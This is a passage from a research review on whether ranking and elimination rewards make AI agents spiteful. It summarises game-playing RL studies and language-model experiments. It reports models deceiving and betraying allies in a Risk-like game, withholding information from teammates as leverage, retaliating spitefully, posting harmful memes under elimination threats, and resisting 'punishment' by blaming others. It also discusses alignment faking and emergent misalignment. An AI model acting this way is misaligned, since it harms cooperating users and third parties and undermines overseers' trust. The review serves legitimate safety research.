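- A tendency that was useful in training may generalise badly. If threats of extreme punishment deter everyone during training, no agent ever carries them out, and nothing in training corrects their severity.

The second mechanism could overcome the weakness in Dan's threat of revenge against Ann, which was that reward gave him no reason to carry it out once he had lost. Selection among whole agents depends on their total results, including the benefit of any attacks that a vengeful character prevented. An agent that really wants revenge can do better than one that only threatens it, provided rivals can recognise the desire. Macé and colleagues cite models by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) in which selection doesn't favour concern for others' payoffs, whether kind or hostile,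 if nobody can observe it. The direct route to success doesn't require rivals to recognise anything, because damage lowers a rival's score whether or not the rival knows why it happened.

Besides selection on absolute performance, suggested remedies include giving agents some reward for benefiting others and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise the spite, or filter vindictive examples out of human data. Agents may sometimes need to punish uncooperative behaviour, however, so developers would need tests that distinguish measured punishment from a wish to hurt the offender.

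Macé and colleagues are cautious about whether these remedies would work. They expect them to matter most if developers otherwise fail to control an AI's goals, but in that case developers may also be unable to predict how training affects its spite. If early motives shape the final goals, developers have to predict both which motives arise and how they combine. If only the final training objective matters, they have to hope that the system adopts it rather than pretending to, and that it applies the objective as intended in new situations. Reducing spite could also make a well-behaved AI easier to exploit, since opponents may offer it worse terms if they don't expect it to retaliate. Macé and colleagues think this effect would be small, and consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

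### From selected harm to valued harm

Selection works on behaviour, so it can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour. In a population of four, an agent's own score minus the others' average equals its own score minus a third of their combined score. An agent that wants to outscore the others' average by as much as possible will therefore make the same choices as one that values every point another agent loses at a third of a point. For example, both will give up 1 point to make another agent lose 6.

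The two agents behave differently when the number of rivals changes. In a field of eleven, the agent that wants to do well relative to the rest stops attacking, because attacking would leave it 0.4 points behind. The agent with a fixed taste for harm still values the victim's loss at 2, so it attacks. This taste now lowers its relative score, so training with fields of different sizes should select against it. The taste for harm would also persist without any ranking.

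An agent could also have learned something much simpler, such as reducing the number beside an opponent's name whenever it loses little by doing so. It wouldn't need any concept of others having preferences it could frustrate. Macé and colleagues accept that their case would weaken if there were evidence that networks don't form this concept, even after long training with other agents. But an agent that aims only to rank well could still be unsafe, because it might treat an ordinary task as a contest and withhold help from a colleague it regards as a competitor.

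Human evolution provides mixed evidence. Macé and colleagues note that people rarely want to impose large costs on everyone, despite a long history of competition, but that the desire for revenge is widespread. People in experiments take revenge even on partners they know they won't meet again. Revenge was probably useful as a deterrent, but people seem to have come to value it for itself. A reader's reply to Macé and colleagues objected that the comparison holds only if training includes competition among many agents, which language model training had not so far included. Ranking attempts against each other, as *ArenaRL* does, doesn't fully answer this objection, because the attempts have almost no way to harm one another.

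Research on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, somewhat supports the worry about generalisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour becomes malicious in unrelated situations. Training on examples of a model exploiting flaws in how a task is scored can be enough to cause this. Training on harmful play could therefore plausibly have wider effects, but a legal move in a game is a much weaker sign of malice than deliberately bad advice or cheating.

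Observing spite in a trained model doesn't show where it came from. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), the language model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower an opponent's score, but it could have learned this from human writing. A direct test would train similar agents on the same games, select some by relative and some by absolute performance, and then let them all give up points to harm others when nobody is ranking them. In 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* listed the effect of relative rewards on conflict among largely unanswered questions. By December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had studied whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful more generally, but had not yet published the results.

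## What game-playing agents learned from placement rewards

Researchers have trained agents in many games with three or more players, mostly to find out how well the agents could play. Few studies counted attacks, so much of the evidence about harm comes from the researchers' descriptions of what the agents did. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and used small neural networks, so an agent's failure to learn a skill is weak evidence about what current systems could learn. How the agents' behaviour changed with the reward is more informative.

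### Pommerman and the danger of one's own bombs

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) adapted the console game Bomberman as a test for learning agents. In the free-for-all version, four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, and the last survivor wins. On each turn, a player can move, wait or lay a bomb. The bomb explodes ten turns later and kills everyone within reach, including the player who laid it. Wooden walls separate the players at the start, so an agent usually has to blast through some of them before it can threaten anyone.

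Many agents learned never to lay a bomb. Resnick and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a strategy that any small change makes worse, even though a very different strategy would do better. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports that agents commonly learn this strategy.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, found that this passivity, which looks like free-riding on other players' attacks, has a simpler cause. A learning agent begins by acting almost at random, so it often dies in the explosion of a bomb it has just laid. They calculated this risk as 38–46% from a typical starting position, depending on the corner, and 16% even on an empty board. In the worst case they describe, a narrow corridor, only one of the 1,953,125 possible sequences of moves leads to safety.

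With a 40% risk of dying from each bomb, an agent that needs eight bombs to reach its opponents has a 1.7% chance of surviving them all. Rewards also come only at the end of the game. The agent therefore experiences many bombs that lead to a loss and almost none that lead to a win.

An agent can also win by doing nothing if its rivals blow themselves up. Suppose three rivals each lay up to three bombs, and each bomb has a 40% chance of killing the rival that lays it. All three rivals kill themselves in 48% of games, and an agent that stays out of the way wins those games. Gao and colleagues call such rewards deceptive because they reinforce whatever the winner happened to be doing. Once the rivals also stop laying bombs, nobody dies and every game ends in a draw.

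To test their explanation, they added a module that ruled out suicidal moves, without changing the reward. For each available action, the module compared the time left before nearby bombs exploded with the number of steps the agent would need to reach safety. Against opponents that never moved, an agent without the module still had not learned to win after 400,000 games. Adding the module improved learning significantly.

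This suggests that the agents were passive mainly because their own weapon was so dangerous to them. But it doesn't rule out free-riding in ordinary games, because opponents that stand still make no attacks for the agents to free-ride on.

The reward for a draw also affects how much an agent gains from fighting. A game of Pommerman is a draw if more than one player is alive at the time limit. Gao and colleagues gave a draw a reward of 0, halfway between a win and a loss. *Backplay* (2018) gave −1 for any result other than a win.

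| Reward used by | Win | Draw | Loss | Average for four equal players if someone always wins | Average if they always draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| *Backplay* | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

Under the first reward, the game isn't constant-sum, and all four players do better on average if nobody fights. A player who is sure of a draw should fight only if its chance of winning is above 50%, which is high for a four-player game. If drawing players instead shared the prizes equally, each would receive −0.5, and the total would be the same as in a game with a winner. Under the second reward, a draw is as bad as a loss, so a player heading for a draw should take any chance of eliminating the others.

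Draws were common. When four copies of the standard baseline program played each other, each won only about 20% of games, so about a fifth had no winner. For competitions, Resnick and colleagues planned to replay drawn games and, after a second draw, to shrink the board until somebody won, as a battle royale does with its safe zone.

The agent in *Backplay* overcame the danger of its own bombs by learning from games played by an expert program. Its training started near the end of a recorded game and gradually moved the starting point back. The agent learned to lay bombs and kick them at its opponents, a technique that Resnick and colleagues note even novice human players don't attempt. Some versions of the reward added 0.1 for each item collected, but none rewarded kills, so the agent learned this new way to kill because it helped to win. This is good evidence that a reward for finishing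 first can teach an agent to harm others. However, an agent has few other ways to win in Pommerman, and it would learn the same thing in a two-player version.

### Rewards for staying alive

Rewarding agents for each moment they survive can produce very different behaviour from rewarding the one that survives longest. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) built a game with a shrinking safe zone, close-range weapons and items that restore health. The zone eventually disappears, so nobody can survive for ever. Fanti calls four versions of the game free-for-alls, but each had only two agents, so no third agent could stay out of a fight between the other two.

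| Version | Reward per step alive | Other rewards | Episode ends when | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | Both are dead | Attacked an opponent within reach but did not seek one out |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | −1 per step dead | Only one is alive | Learned not to attack each other |
| 4 | 1 | −1 per step dead, 100 for a kill, −100 for dying | Only one is alive | Behaved inconsistently and rarely killed |

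Versions 2 and 3 produced what Fanti calls "pacifist" agents, even though both versions look more competitive than version 1. This is probably because a kill ends the episode, so the killer stops earning a reward for each further step. Finishing first rather than second is worth only about as much as surviving one more step. An agent that kills its opponent with 200 steps to go gives up about 200 points, before discounting, to gain one or two.

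In version 1, the survivor keeps earning points after a kill, and a dead opponent can no longer attack or take health items. Agents killed more often in this version than in the other three, but still less than once per episode on average.

Version 4 gave 100 points for a kill, but a long peaceful life was also worth up to 100 points, because Fanti's training method discounted rewards by 1% per step (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on). An agent that attacks an equal opponent is as likely to lose 100 points as to gain them, so the attack is worth nothing on average. Waiting is worth more as long as many steps remain. Fanti also concludes that early fights were not worth the risk, and suggests either raising the reward for kills or removing it and relying on indirect competition.

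These agents are therefore poor evidence that placement rewards make agents peaceful. Under a pure placement reward, the survivor would receive the same prize however long the game lasted, and killing the only opponent would secure it. The experiment is still a useful warning that agents can appear cooperative because of a detail of how episodes end. But Fanti changed both the reward and the ending rule between versions 1 and 2, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

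In Shmakov and colleagues' four-player Tron, players harm one another by cutting off space with the walls they leave behind. The game has a similar mixture of rewards. Each move survived earns 1 point and an untied first place earns only 10, so an agent that wins after 20 moves gets about 30 points, while one that crashes after 40 moves gets about 39. If the game ends once one player is left, the leader has a reason to delay the final kill.

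Shmakov and colleagues ran a tournament of 25,000 games between twelve programs on a 15-by-15 board. The best program had trained against a simple one that drove straight ahead and turned when something blocked its path. Agents that had trained against copies of themselves did worse. The researchers call the analysis preliminary. It records only the order in which players crashed, so a player that hit its own wall counts the same as one that a rival had trapped. The results therefore don't show whether the better agents were more aggressive.

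*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) rewarded survival in a much larger world, an early version of the platform described at the start. Up to 128 agents at a time received 1 point for each step they stayed alive and nothing for outliving anyone else. They needed water and food, which was limited. Each point of damage transferred one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. The strongest attack killed a healthy agent in one blow and gave the attacker enough food and water for ten steps.

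As the population grew, the agents spread out across the map to avoid competition. They learned to keep their distance, because the first to strike at close range won, and to attack opportunistically from the edge of their range. Populations that had trained with combat defeated those that had only learned to forage. Agents can therefore learn to attack even when they aren't ranked, if attacking gets them food.

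The world also gave agents little reason to attack just to have fewer competitors. Whenever the population fell below its limit, the simulation added a new agent at each step, so a dead rival was soon replaced. But in a battle royale, every death brings the survivors closer to first place. The main experiments can't show which rivals the agents would have chosen, because the software automatically targeted the one with the lowest health.

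### Protecting a place in mahjong

The mahjong program Suphx is a clearer example of training for final place. In four-player Japanese mahjong, players can do both targeted and general damage. Completing a hand with a rival's discarded tile takes points from that rival alone, while drawing the winning tile takes points from all three rivals.

Tenhou rewards only the final ranking, so Li and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the final reward from the scores so far. Suphx's reward for a round was the change in this prediction, so Suphx could lose points in a round and still receive a positive reward if its expected final place improved.

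Suppose Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan enter the last round with 35,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 15,000 points. Ann has an 80% chance of finishing first and will otherwise finish second. As a 10-dan player, she would receive 60 for first and 30 for second, so her expected reward is 54. She discards a tile that lets Dan complete a hand worth 2,000 points. The game ends with Ann on 33,000 and Ben still on 30,000, so Ann finishes first. She lost 2,000 points in the round, but her reward for it is 60 − 54 = +6.

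This harms Ben even though he loses no points, because the game ends before he can catch up. A count of attacks would miss this harm, as it would with the exchange of chips in Gifting.

Li and colleagues don't establish how often Suphx itself gave this kind of help. Suphx declined to declare a winning hand that would have left it in last place, which is more direct evidence that it had learned to play for its place. By declining, it did less immediate damage to its rivals than a player rewarded for points would have.

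### Interference and contact penalties in racing

People who design racing agents often worry that the agents will obstruct their rivals instead of driving well. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) warns that rewarding only the winner encourages agents to focus "primarily on interfering with one another". It adds that such a reward makes training unstable and gives too little feedback during the race. But it reports no results from agents trained this way, so the claim about interference is a designer's judgement rather than a measured effect.

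The study simulates races between two cars. Once per lap, each agent decides how much fuel and battery energy to use and whether to stop for new tyres. The cars affect each other only through the air. On the simulated Bahrain track, a car 0.2 to 1.35 seconds behind another loses time in the leading car's wake.

After each lap, the designers subtract the agent's time gap to the other car from its reward. A car that is ahead has a negative gap, so it receives a positive reward. The winner also receives a bonus roughly equal to the total of these lap rewards.

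The study's equations imply that the two cars' total reward is constant, although the study describes the result as a non-zero-sum game. Each car's gap is the negative of the other's, so their lap rewards cancel out, and exactly one car receives the bonus unless they finish level. Slowing the rival by a second is still worth as much as driving a second faster. If interference declined, the cause was probably the more frequent feedback or the way the agents learned. Each started with a strategy trained to minimise its own race time, and further training added only a correction for the rival's behaviour.

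In the race the study describes in detail, the best agent avoided interference rather than causing it. It followed about 1.6 seconds behind its opponent, just outside the wake, and saved fuel. It then stopped for new tyres three laps before the other car and used them to get ahead, a common Formula 1 tactic called the undercut. It won by 12.82 seconds after about 90 minutes. The race had only two cars, so no third driver could benefit from a duel.

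Designers face a harder problem when cars can collide. Gran Turismo Sophy, a program Sony unveiled in 2022, raced leading human players in the video game Gran Turismo. Sony rewarded it mainly for progress around the track, with a bonus for overtaking and penalties for collisions, so it didn't learn from a pure placement reward either.

A penalty for contact discourages ramming even when ramming would improve the driver's place, but the right size is hard to choose. Suppose only the winner receives a prize, worth 1. At the last corner, a nudge might raise a driver's chance of winning from 10% to 90%, so only a penalty above 0.8 would deter it. But with a penalty of 1, a fair attempt to overtake that adds 5 percentage points to the driver's chance is not worthwhile if the risk of accidental contact is above 5%. The driver becomes timid, and a bolder rival can cut in front, expecting the driver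 to brake.

Penalising only the driver at fault would reduce this problem, but a program would have to determine who caused each collision. A contact penalty also doesn't cover other kinds of interference. In the Formula 1 simulation, the cars never touch, but the leader can still slow a follower that stays in its wake.

### Rewards for hits and kills

When designers reward damage directly, we can learn little from agents' aggression about the effect of ranking. For example, *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, 2020) used the standard battle between two armies of 64 in MAgent, a simulator for large groups of agents. Each agent received 0.2 for attacking an enemy and 5 for killing one. It lost 0.1 when an enemy attacked or killed it, 0.1 for attacking an empty square and 0.005 for each move. Ren kept these settings to encourage attacks.

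With these rewards, an agent that kills an enemy and then dies still gains 4.9 points. If each army loses an agent this way, both gain points, so the reward is far from constant-sum. The agents learned to fight battles with very heavy losses on both sides. The table gives averages for three of the 18 trained programs, calculated from Ren's totals over about 15,000 games per program.

| Program | Games won | Enemies killed per game | Own agents lost per game |
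|---|---|---|---|
| Ren's best program | 75% | 61.5 | 46.1 |
| A program using an earlier method | 36% | 43.3 | 55.3 |
| A program using Ren's other method | 26% | 48.5 | 59.4 |

The third program killed more enemies than the second but won fewer battles, so a developer who selected for winning by counting kills would pick the wrong one.

A closer comparison comes from Melting Pot, a set of games for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners and opponents (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). In one of the games, King of the Hill, two teams of four compete for the hill, an area in the middle of the map. Normally, every member of a team receives 1 point for each frame in which the team controls the hill. For some agents, the researchers instead gave 1 point for removing an opponent while the agent's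 team controlled the hill.

Agents trained with the normal reward spent most of their time near the hill. Agents trained with the same learning algorithm but rewarded for removals waited where opponents re-entered the game and attacked them there, which players call spawn camping.

Spawn camping was also effective at holding the hill. A separately trained team that used the same algorithm and the normal reward scored −3 on average against the opponents that stayed near the hill and −156 against the spawn campers. Agents that acted at random scored about −990. Training on the normal reward had not produced this strategy, even though it worked well under that reward. A reward for removing opponents can therefore change what agents learn even when both rewards favour controlling the hill. The game has two teams, so this result doesn't show what agents would learn from a free-for-all ranking.

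Agents may also become aggressive because they train alongside aggressive agents. In Melting Pot's Territory: Rooms, nine agents earn rewards by claiming parts of a map, and they can attack one another and destroy territory. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on this normal reward alongside others rewarded for extreme aggression. The agents with the normal reward became fairly aggressive too, although they still mainly pursued territory.

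Members of one peaceful population scored an average of 236 when they played among themselves, 186 when one aggressive agent joined eight of them, and 27 when one of them played among eight aggressive agents. An agent trained specifically to play among eight aggressive agents scored 273, more than the peaceful agents averaged among themselves. Leibo and colleagues explain that a newcomer can do well among aggressive agents by waiting for them to fight and then claiming the territory they leave behind. The newcomer benefits from the fighting as an uninvolved rival does in a ranked contest, although this game has no ranking.

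If some agents in a training population receive rewards for kills, the others may learn to fight even if their own reward depends only on placement. A study of placement rewards would need to give every agent the same reward to rule out this influence.

The comparison would also need to change only the reward. None of the projects described here used the same game to train agents for their own score, for final place and, with two players, for winning or losing. Pommerman could support such a comparison if all the agents had the module that prevents suicide, so that a tendency to avoid their own bombs didn't hide the effect of the reward. Tied players would have to share the prizes, and the game would have to end in the same way under every reward. Researchers could then record how often agents gave up a safe move to attack, whom they attacked and who benefited.

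## How language-model agents behave when ranked or eliminated

Game-playing agents usually start out acting almost at random, so what they do to their rivals comes mainly from their rewards. A language model already has habits learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about competition, and its developer has usually trained it to be helpful and avoid harm. In most experiments on competing language models, including *Agent Island*, researchers tell a finished model in its instructions that it is in a contest, and they don't train it further on what happens there.

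Such experiments show how already trained models behave when someone ranks them or threatens to remove them, but not how training on rank would change them. Training on rank reinforces whatever improved a model's place, whereas a model following instructions may attack because competitors in human writing often do, even if the attack doesn't help it.

### Threatening debaters with removal

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had groups of language models work on a shared task over several rounds. Each model read the others' proposals before writing its next one. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that they were in a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". They also told the models to put the task first. The control was an ordinary debate without the threat. The smaller group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3,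 Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The tasks were short persuasive essays, research proposals and factual questions that take a lot of searching to answer.

Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for flattery, inflammatory tone, puffery (exaggerated praise of one's own work) and aggressiveness. Under the threat, the average of the four scores rose from 0.27 to 1.18 for essays, from 0.25 to 1.15 for research proposals and from 0.07 to 0.19 for factual questions. Puffery had the highest score on every task, but aggressiveness comes closest to measuring attempts to damage a rival.

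| Average aggressiveness | Essays | Research proposals | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, no threat | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Four models, threat | 1.17 | 1.59 | 0.31 |
| Four models, threat and fair judge | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Four models, threat and peer review | 0.69 | 0.31 | – |
| Ten models, threat | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Ten models, threat and fair judge | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

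The threat had much less effect when the question had a correct answer. This makes sense if models criticise rivals to win over an evaluator, since criticism can change the verdict on an essay more than the verdict on a fact. But the scoring rules count both insulting a rival and calling its idea incomplete or inferior as aggressive, and a good debater often has to point out what a proposal lacks.

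Ma and colleagues conclude that increasing the group from four models to ten had little effect on competitive behaviour. But aggressiveness was lower in the larger group on all three tasks, which is consistent with Konrad's free-rider argument. However, several of the six added models were relatively restrained, and there was no ten-model debate without the threat for comparison. Free-riding should also matter less here, because a debater can criticise every rival in one paragraph. One model dismissed three rivals' plans together as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric".

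The fair judge was a model outside the contest that scored every proposal after each round and listed its weaknesses. With four debaters, it reduced aggressiveness by about half for essays and almost 90% for research proposals. On the factual questions, however, the share of correct answers fell from 20% to 10%, compared with 24% in the debate without a threat. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses that a difficult search requires. A biased judge, which praised one agent whatever it wrote, also reduced aggressiveness but encouraged flattery. Part of the fair judge's effect may therefore come from the debaters having a judge to write for, fair or not.

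Under peer review, the debaters voted each round for the worst proposal, and the group eliminated its author. The debates became milder, but the debaters may have expressed some of their hostility through their votes instead. A model rated their explanations of their votes for scapegoating, or voting against someone to protect oneself, on the same scale of 0 to 4. Scapegoating rose over the rounds from 0.08 to 0.42 for essays and from 0.04 to 0.48 for research proposals. Part of the increase could come from changes in which models were voting, because the group working on research proposals always eliminated Claude Opus 4 in the first round.

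The groups usually eliminated Claude Opus 4 first and Grok 4 second, which left o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This order matches the models' standing on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences, with lower-ranked models eliminated earlier. Because there was only one winner, Münster's targeting result implies that a debater who wanted to win should have tried to eliminate the strongest rival. The debaters seem mostly to have judged whose proposal was worst, as they were asked to do.

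### Harm to people outside the contest

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *MemeEconomy*, studied a contest that mainly harmed people outside it. In each round, a model read about a real event that had gone viral, then chose a meme and an online community to post it in. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some of the memes used slurs, mocked people's disability or ethnicity, presented false claims as fact or called for violence. The instructions warned that offensive memes had a 30% chance of being removed and penalized.

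In the tournament, ten models chose at the same time and could see a leaderboard. A harmful meme hurt the people it mocked, who were not players, and took no karma from rivals. Rivals affected one another only when their choices coincided. If two posted to the same community, both earned 30% less, and if they chose the same image, both earned 15% less.

The table lists the models by their final place in the tournament and shows how often each chose a harmful meme. The models also played alone, either with an ordinary karma target or with a much higher target and a threat of elimination.

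| Model, by final place | Alone, no threat | Alone, elimination threat | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qwen3-235B | 31.3% | 57.6% | 21.7% |
| 2. GPT-5.1 | 39.1% | 60.9% | 21.7% |
| 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 44.4% | 23.3% |
| 4. Mistral Large | 37.9% | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| 5. Gemini 3 Flash | 26.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| 6. Mistral Small 4 | 31.0% | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| 7. Qwen3-32B | 45.5% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
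| 8. Qwen3-8B | 37.5% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| 9. Gemma 3 12B | 78.8% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| 10. Gemma 3 27B | 72.4% | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| Average | 42.9% | 57.8% | 46.3% |

The elimination threat increased harmful choices in every model. The tournament had no consistent effect. Compared with playing alone without a threat, six models chose harmful memes more often in the tournament and four chose them less often, with an average difference of only about three percentage points. The comparison is loose because the tournament also penalized matching choices and had the models reason about their competitors. Still, there is little sign here that a leaderboard alone makes models more willing to harm outsiders.

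The three models with the fewest harmful choices finished first, second and third, and the two with the most finished last. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the market rewards ethical behaviour, but this follows largely from how they set the payoffs. If a meme has a base value of b and the model posts it in the right community, it earns 6b. A harmful meme has a 30% chance of losing 4b instead, so its expected value is

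0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b.

Harmful memes had slightly higher base values on average, but after accounting for the risk of removal, the best funny meme had a higher expected value than any harmful one in all 98 events tested. If that risk had been small enough, some harmful memes would have been the better choice, and the same ranking would have rewarded models for posting them. The models knew the risk of removal but not the base values, and they seem to have expected offensive content to be more popular than it was.

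In a more controlled experiment, Sakib and colleagues tested the parts of the threat separately. Three models each played alone through the same 33 events. Harmful choices did not increase when the models were told to pursue karma aggressively, when the instructions used threatening language without an elimination rule, or when the target was raised. They rose from 29.6% to 38.8% when the instructions included a calmly worded rule that the model would be eliminated if it missed the higher target. The 95% interval for this increase is wide, at 1.0 to 17.3 percentage points, but a threat of elimination can apparently increase harm even without rivals. *The Hunger Game Debate* introduced rivalry and the threat of removal together, so it can't show which made the debaters more aggressive.

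### Giving up points to hold a rival down

A harmful meme lowered a model's karma on average, but the models didn't know this when they chose one. In *neuralFOMO*, by contrast, eight models could see exactly how many points they would give up to lower a rival's score. Each model chose one of four ways to award points to itself and another model. It could then change its choice twice, first after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing a move the researchers had assigned to the other model. The first version had these options.

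| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

A model maximizing only its own score should choose A, while one trying to finish ahead should choose B. Options C and D give up more points than B without increasing the lead, so trying to win doesn't explain choosing them. Qwen-3-30B moved from A to C after seeing the other model make an aggressive move. It gave up four points, although B would have given it the same lead with a loss of only one. The choice therefore looks like retaliation or spite, unless it was a mistake.

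Llama-4-Maverick tried most persistently to lower the other model's score. In the second version, where harsher options did widen the lead, it switched to options that made its opponent lose many points, even when it lost points itself. DeepSeek retaliated in the third version. When the other model picked an option that made both of them lose points, DeepSeek chose the same option and took −3 points when it could have had 5. It explained that it would not let the other model exploit it, although this was the last turn and retaliating could not deter any later move.

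Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B at every turn in the first version. Compared with A, this gave them one point less and the other model five points less. Claude defended this as a positive-sum outcome, but the two models' combined score would have been 12 under A, instead of 6. *neuralFOMO* treats their choice as disguised competitiveness, yet it calls Mistral-Small cooperative for reliably choosing the same option and talking about fairness. The choices alone can't justify the different labels. All three models may have cared about relative standing or preferred an option that looked moderate.

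The experiment is evidence that some models will accept a worse result for themselves to limit a rival's, at least when their instructions repeatedly draw attention to how the two compare. It had only two players, so it doesn't test whether additional rivals make this behavior more or less likely.

### Alliances that nobody enforces

Uninvolved rivals matter much more in the game from *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a simplified version of *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret pair of regions to conquer. The first to control both wins, and the others get nothing. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. They can negotiate in private, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but the game doesn't enforce agreements. The researchers ran over 1,100 games, some with one human and three models,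 others with only models. The models came from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families.

In one game, the player Yellow deceived Blue on turn 3 by hiding that their objectives conflicted. Yellow then allied with both Blue and Green. On turn 6, it betrayed Green by persuading Blue to attack Green, and benefited while Blue did the fighting. Blue later turned on Yellow, which pretended to forgive it on turn 7 and was using its support again by turn 14. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won. The final betrayal fits a winner-take-all schedule, since an ally's goodwill is worth nothing once the game is over.

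Most games were probably less treacherous. In games matched to the human players' starting positions, the average model kept 70.2% of its agreements, compared with 65.4% for the humans. It sent at least one deceptive message in 20.2% of its negotiations, judging by the private reasoning it wrote before acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, deceived others in 31.2% of its negotiations but kept 77.7% of its agreements, both higher than the average model's rates. A player that deceives more often therefore doesn't necessarily break more agreements, since it can mislead an ally about its aims and still do what it promised.

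The players that won more often were also more willing to attack someone they had negotiated with. Humans won 41.5% of their games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%, while the average model won 22.0%. The average model mostly negotiated with one set of players and attacked another. It scored 0.930 on a measure where higher values mean less overlap between the two sets, compared with 0.845 for humans and 0.838 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results don't show whether attacking negotiating partners caused the wins, or whether the better players followed the targeting rule by attacking the rival closest to winning.

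O'Neill and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by changing the instructions and replaying 162 starting positions. With the original instructions, the models won 22.2% of games. Telling a model to use deception where necessary raised this to 32.7%, or 17 more games. Separate instructions to bargain harder and to seek more support from opponents each raised it to 30.9%, so the deception instruction worked only slightly better than either.

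### Withholding help without a contest

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that some models withhold help even when there is no prize for coming first, so a model that refuses to help a competitor may not be trying to hold it back. They put ten copies of the same model in a group, gave each agent tasks that required information held by the others, and instructed them all to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. An agent lost nothing by sharing information and kept a copy of what it sent.

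If every agent had asked for what it needed, answered requests and submitted its work promptly, the group would have completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number, groups of o3-mini 50%, and groups of the more capable o3 only 17%.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests automatically, groups of o3 reached 95% of the maximum, which showed they were capable of the work. When the system made the requests and the agents answered them, the groups reached only 15%. o3 wrote about deliberately withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

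Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as unwilling to cooperate, because its groups reached only 17% when the system made the requests. This is less convincing, because the same groups had reached 50% when they made their own requests, and they had answered almost 95% of them. Automated requests may have disrupted whatever way of working the agents had developed.

The agents could see one another's revenue, which may have led them to compete anyway. Hiding this information, the public messages and the agents' earlier private notes increased output by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini, so comparison with others may have done some harm. But o3 still reached only about 21% of the maximum, and Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse, perhaps because it had used the information to coordinate.

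Paying agents $1,000 for each piece of information they shared almost tripled o3's output, but this doesn't establish why agents withheld information without payment. A piece was worth roughly $2,500 to the agent that received it, since a task needed four pieces and earned $10,000. Sharing one would raise the other nine agents' average revenue by about $280. An agent that wanted to stay ahead of that average would refuse to share for free but accept $1,000, and an indifferent agent might do the same. Models also wrote about trading information, so some may have been bargaining rather than trying to outdo anyone. To attribute a ranked model's withholding to rivalry, we would need to see it share more without the ranking.

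### Role-play, wording and model judges

A language model may respond to the threat of removal from a platform as a character in a story would, because the threat resembles the start of one. After the debates, Ma and colleagues told each model that it had lost, regardless of the actual result, and asked whether it accepted its punishment. o3 always accepted in the group of four but only 1.3% of the time in the group of ten, where it otherwise named another participant as more deserving of the punishment. The larger group had more participants to blame, but such a large change suggests that the answers depend heavily on the setting and don't reveal a stable attitude to losing.

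Sakib and colleagues tested whether a model's own survival mattered by asking three models to advise a client instead of playing for themselves. If models chose harmful memes mainly to save themselves, they should have recommended fewer of them. Instead, they recommended harmful memes 9.1 percentage points more often on average. They seem to have been pursuing the goal in their instructions, whoever stood to benefit. (Role-play can still do real damage if the model controls real accounts or tools. But its behaviour may then change with the story, which makes it harder to predict from one experiment.)

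The instructions in several of these studies also encourage rivalry more directly than a ranking alone would. *The Hunger Game Debate* tells models that the game is zero-sum, and *neuralFOMO* repeatedly tells them how they compare with a competitor and invites them to reconsider. *MemeEconomy* provides some evidence that such encouragement isn't necessary, since its elimination rule had an effect even when worded calmly, and more aggressive wording made little further difference.

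The studies also differ in how much they depend on language models as judges. In the debates, a language model assigned all the aggressiveness scores. If it were consistently harsh, it would raise the scores both with and without the threat, so the comparison would still be useful. The comparison would be less reliable if the judge reacted to talk of winning and losing, because the threat encourages such talk.

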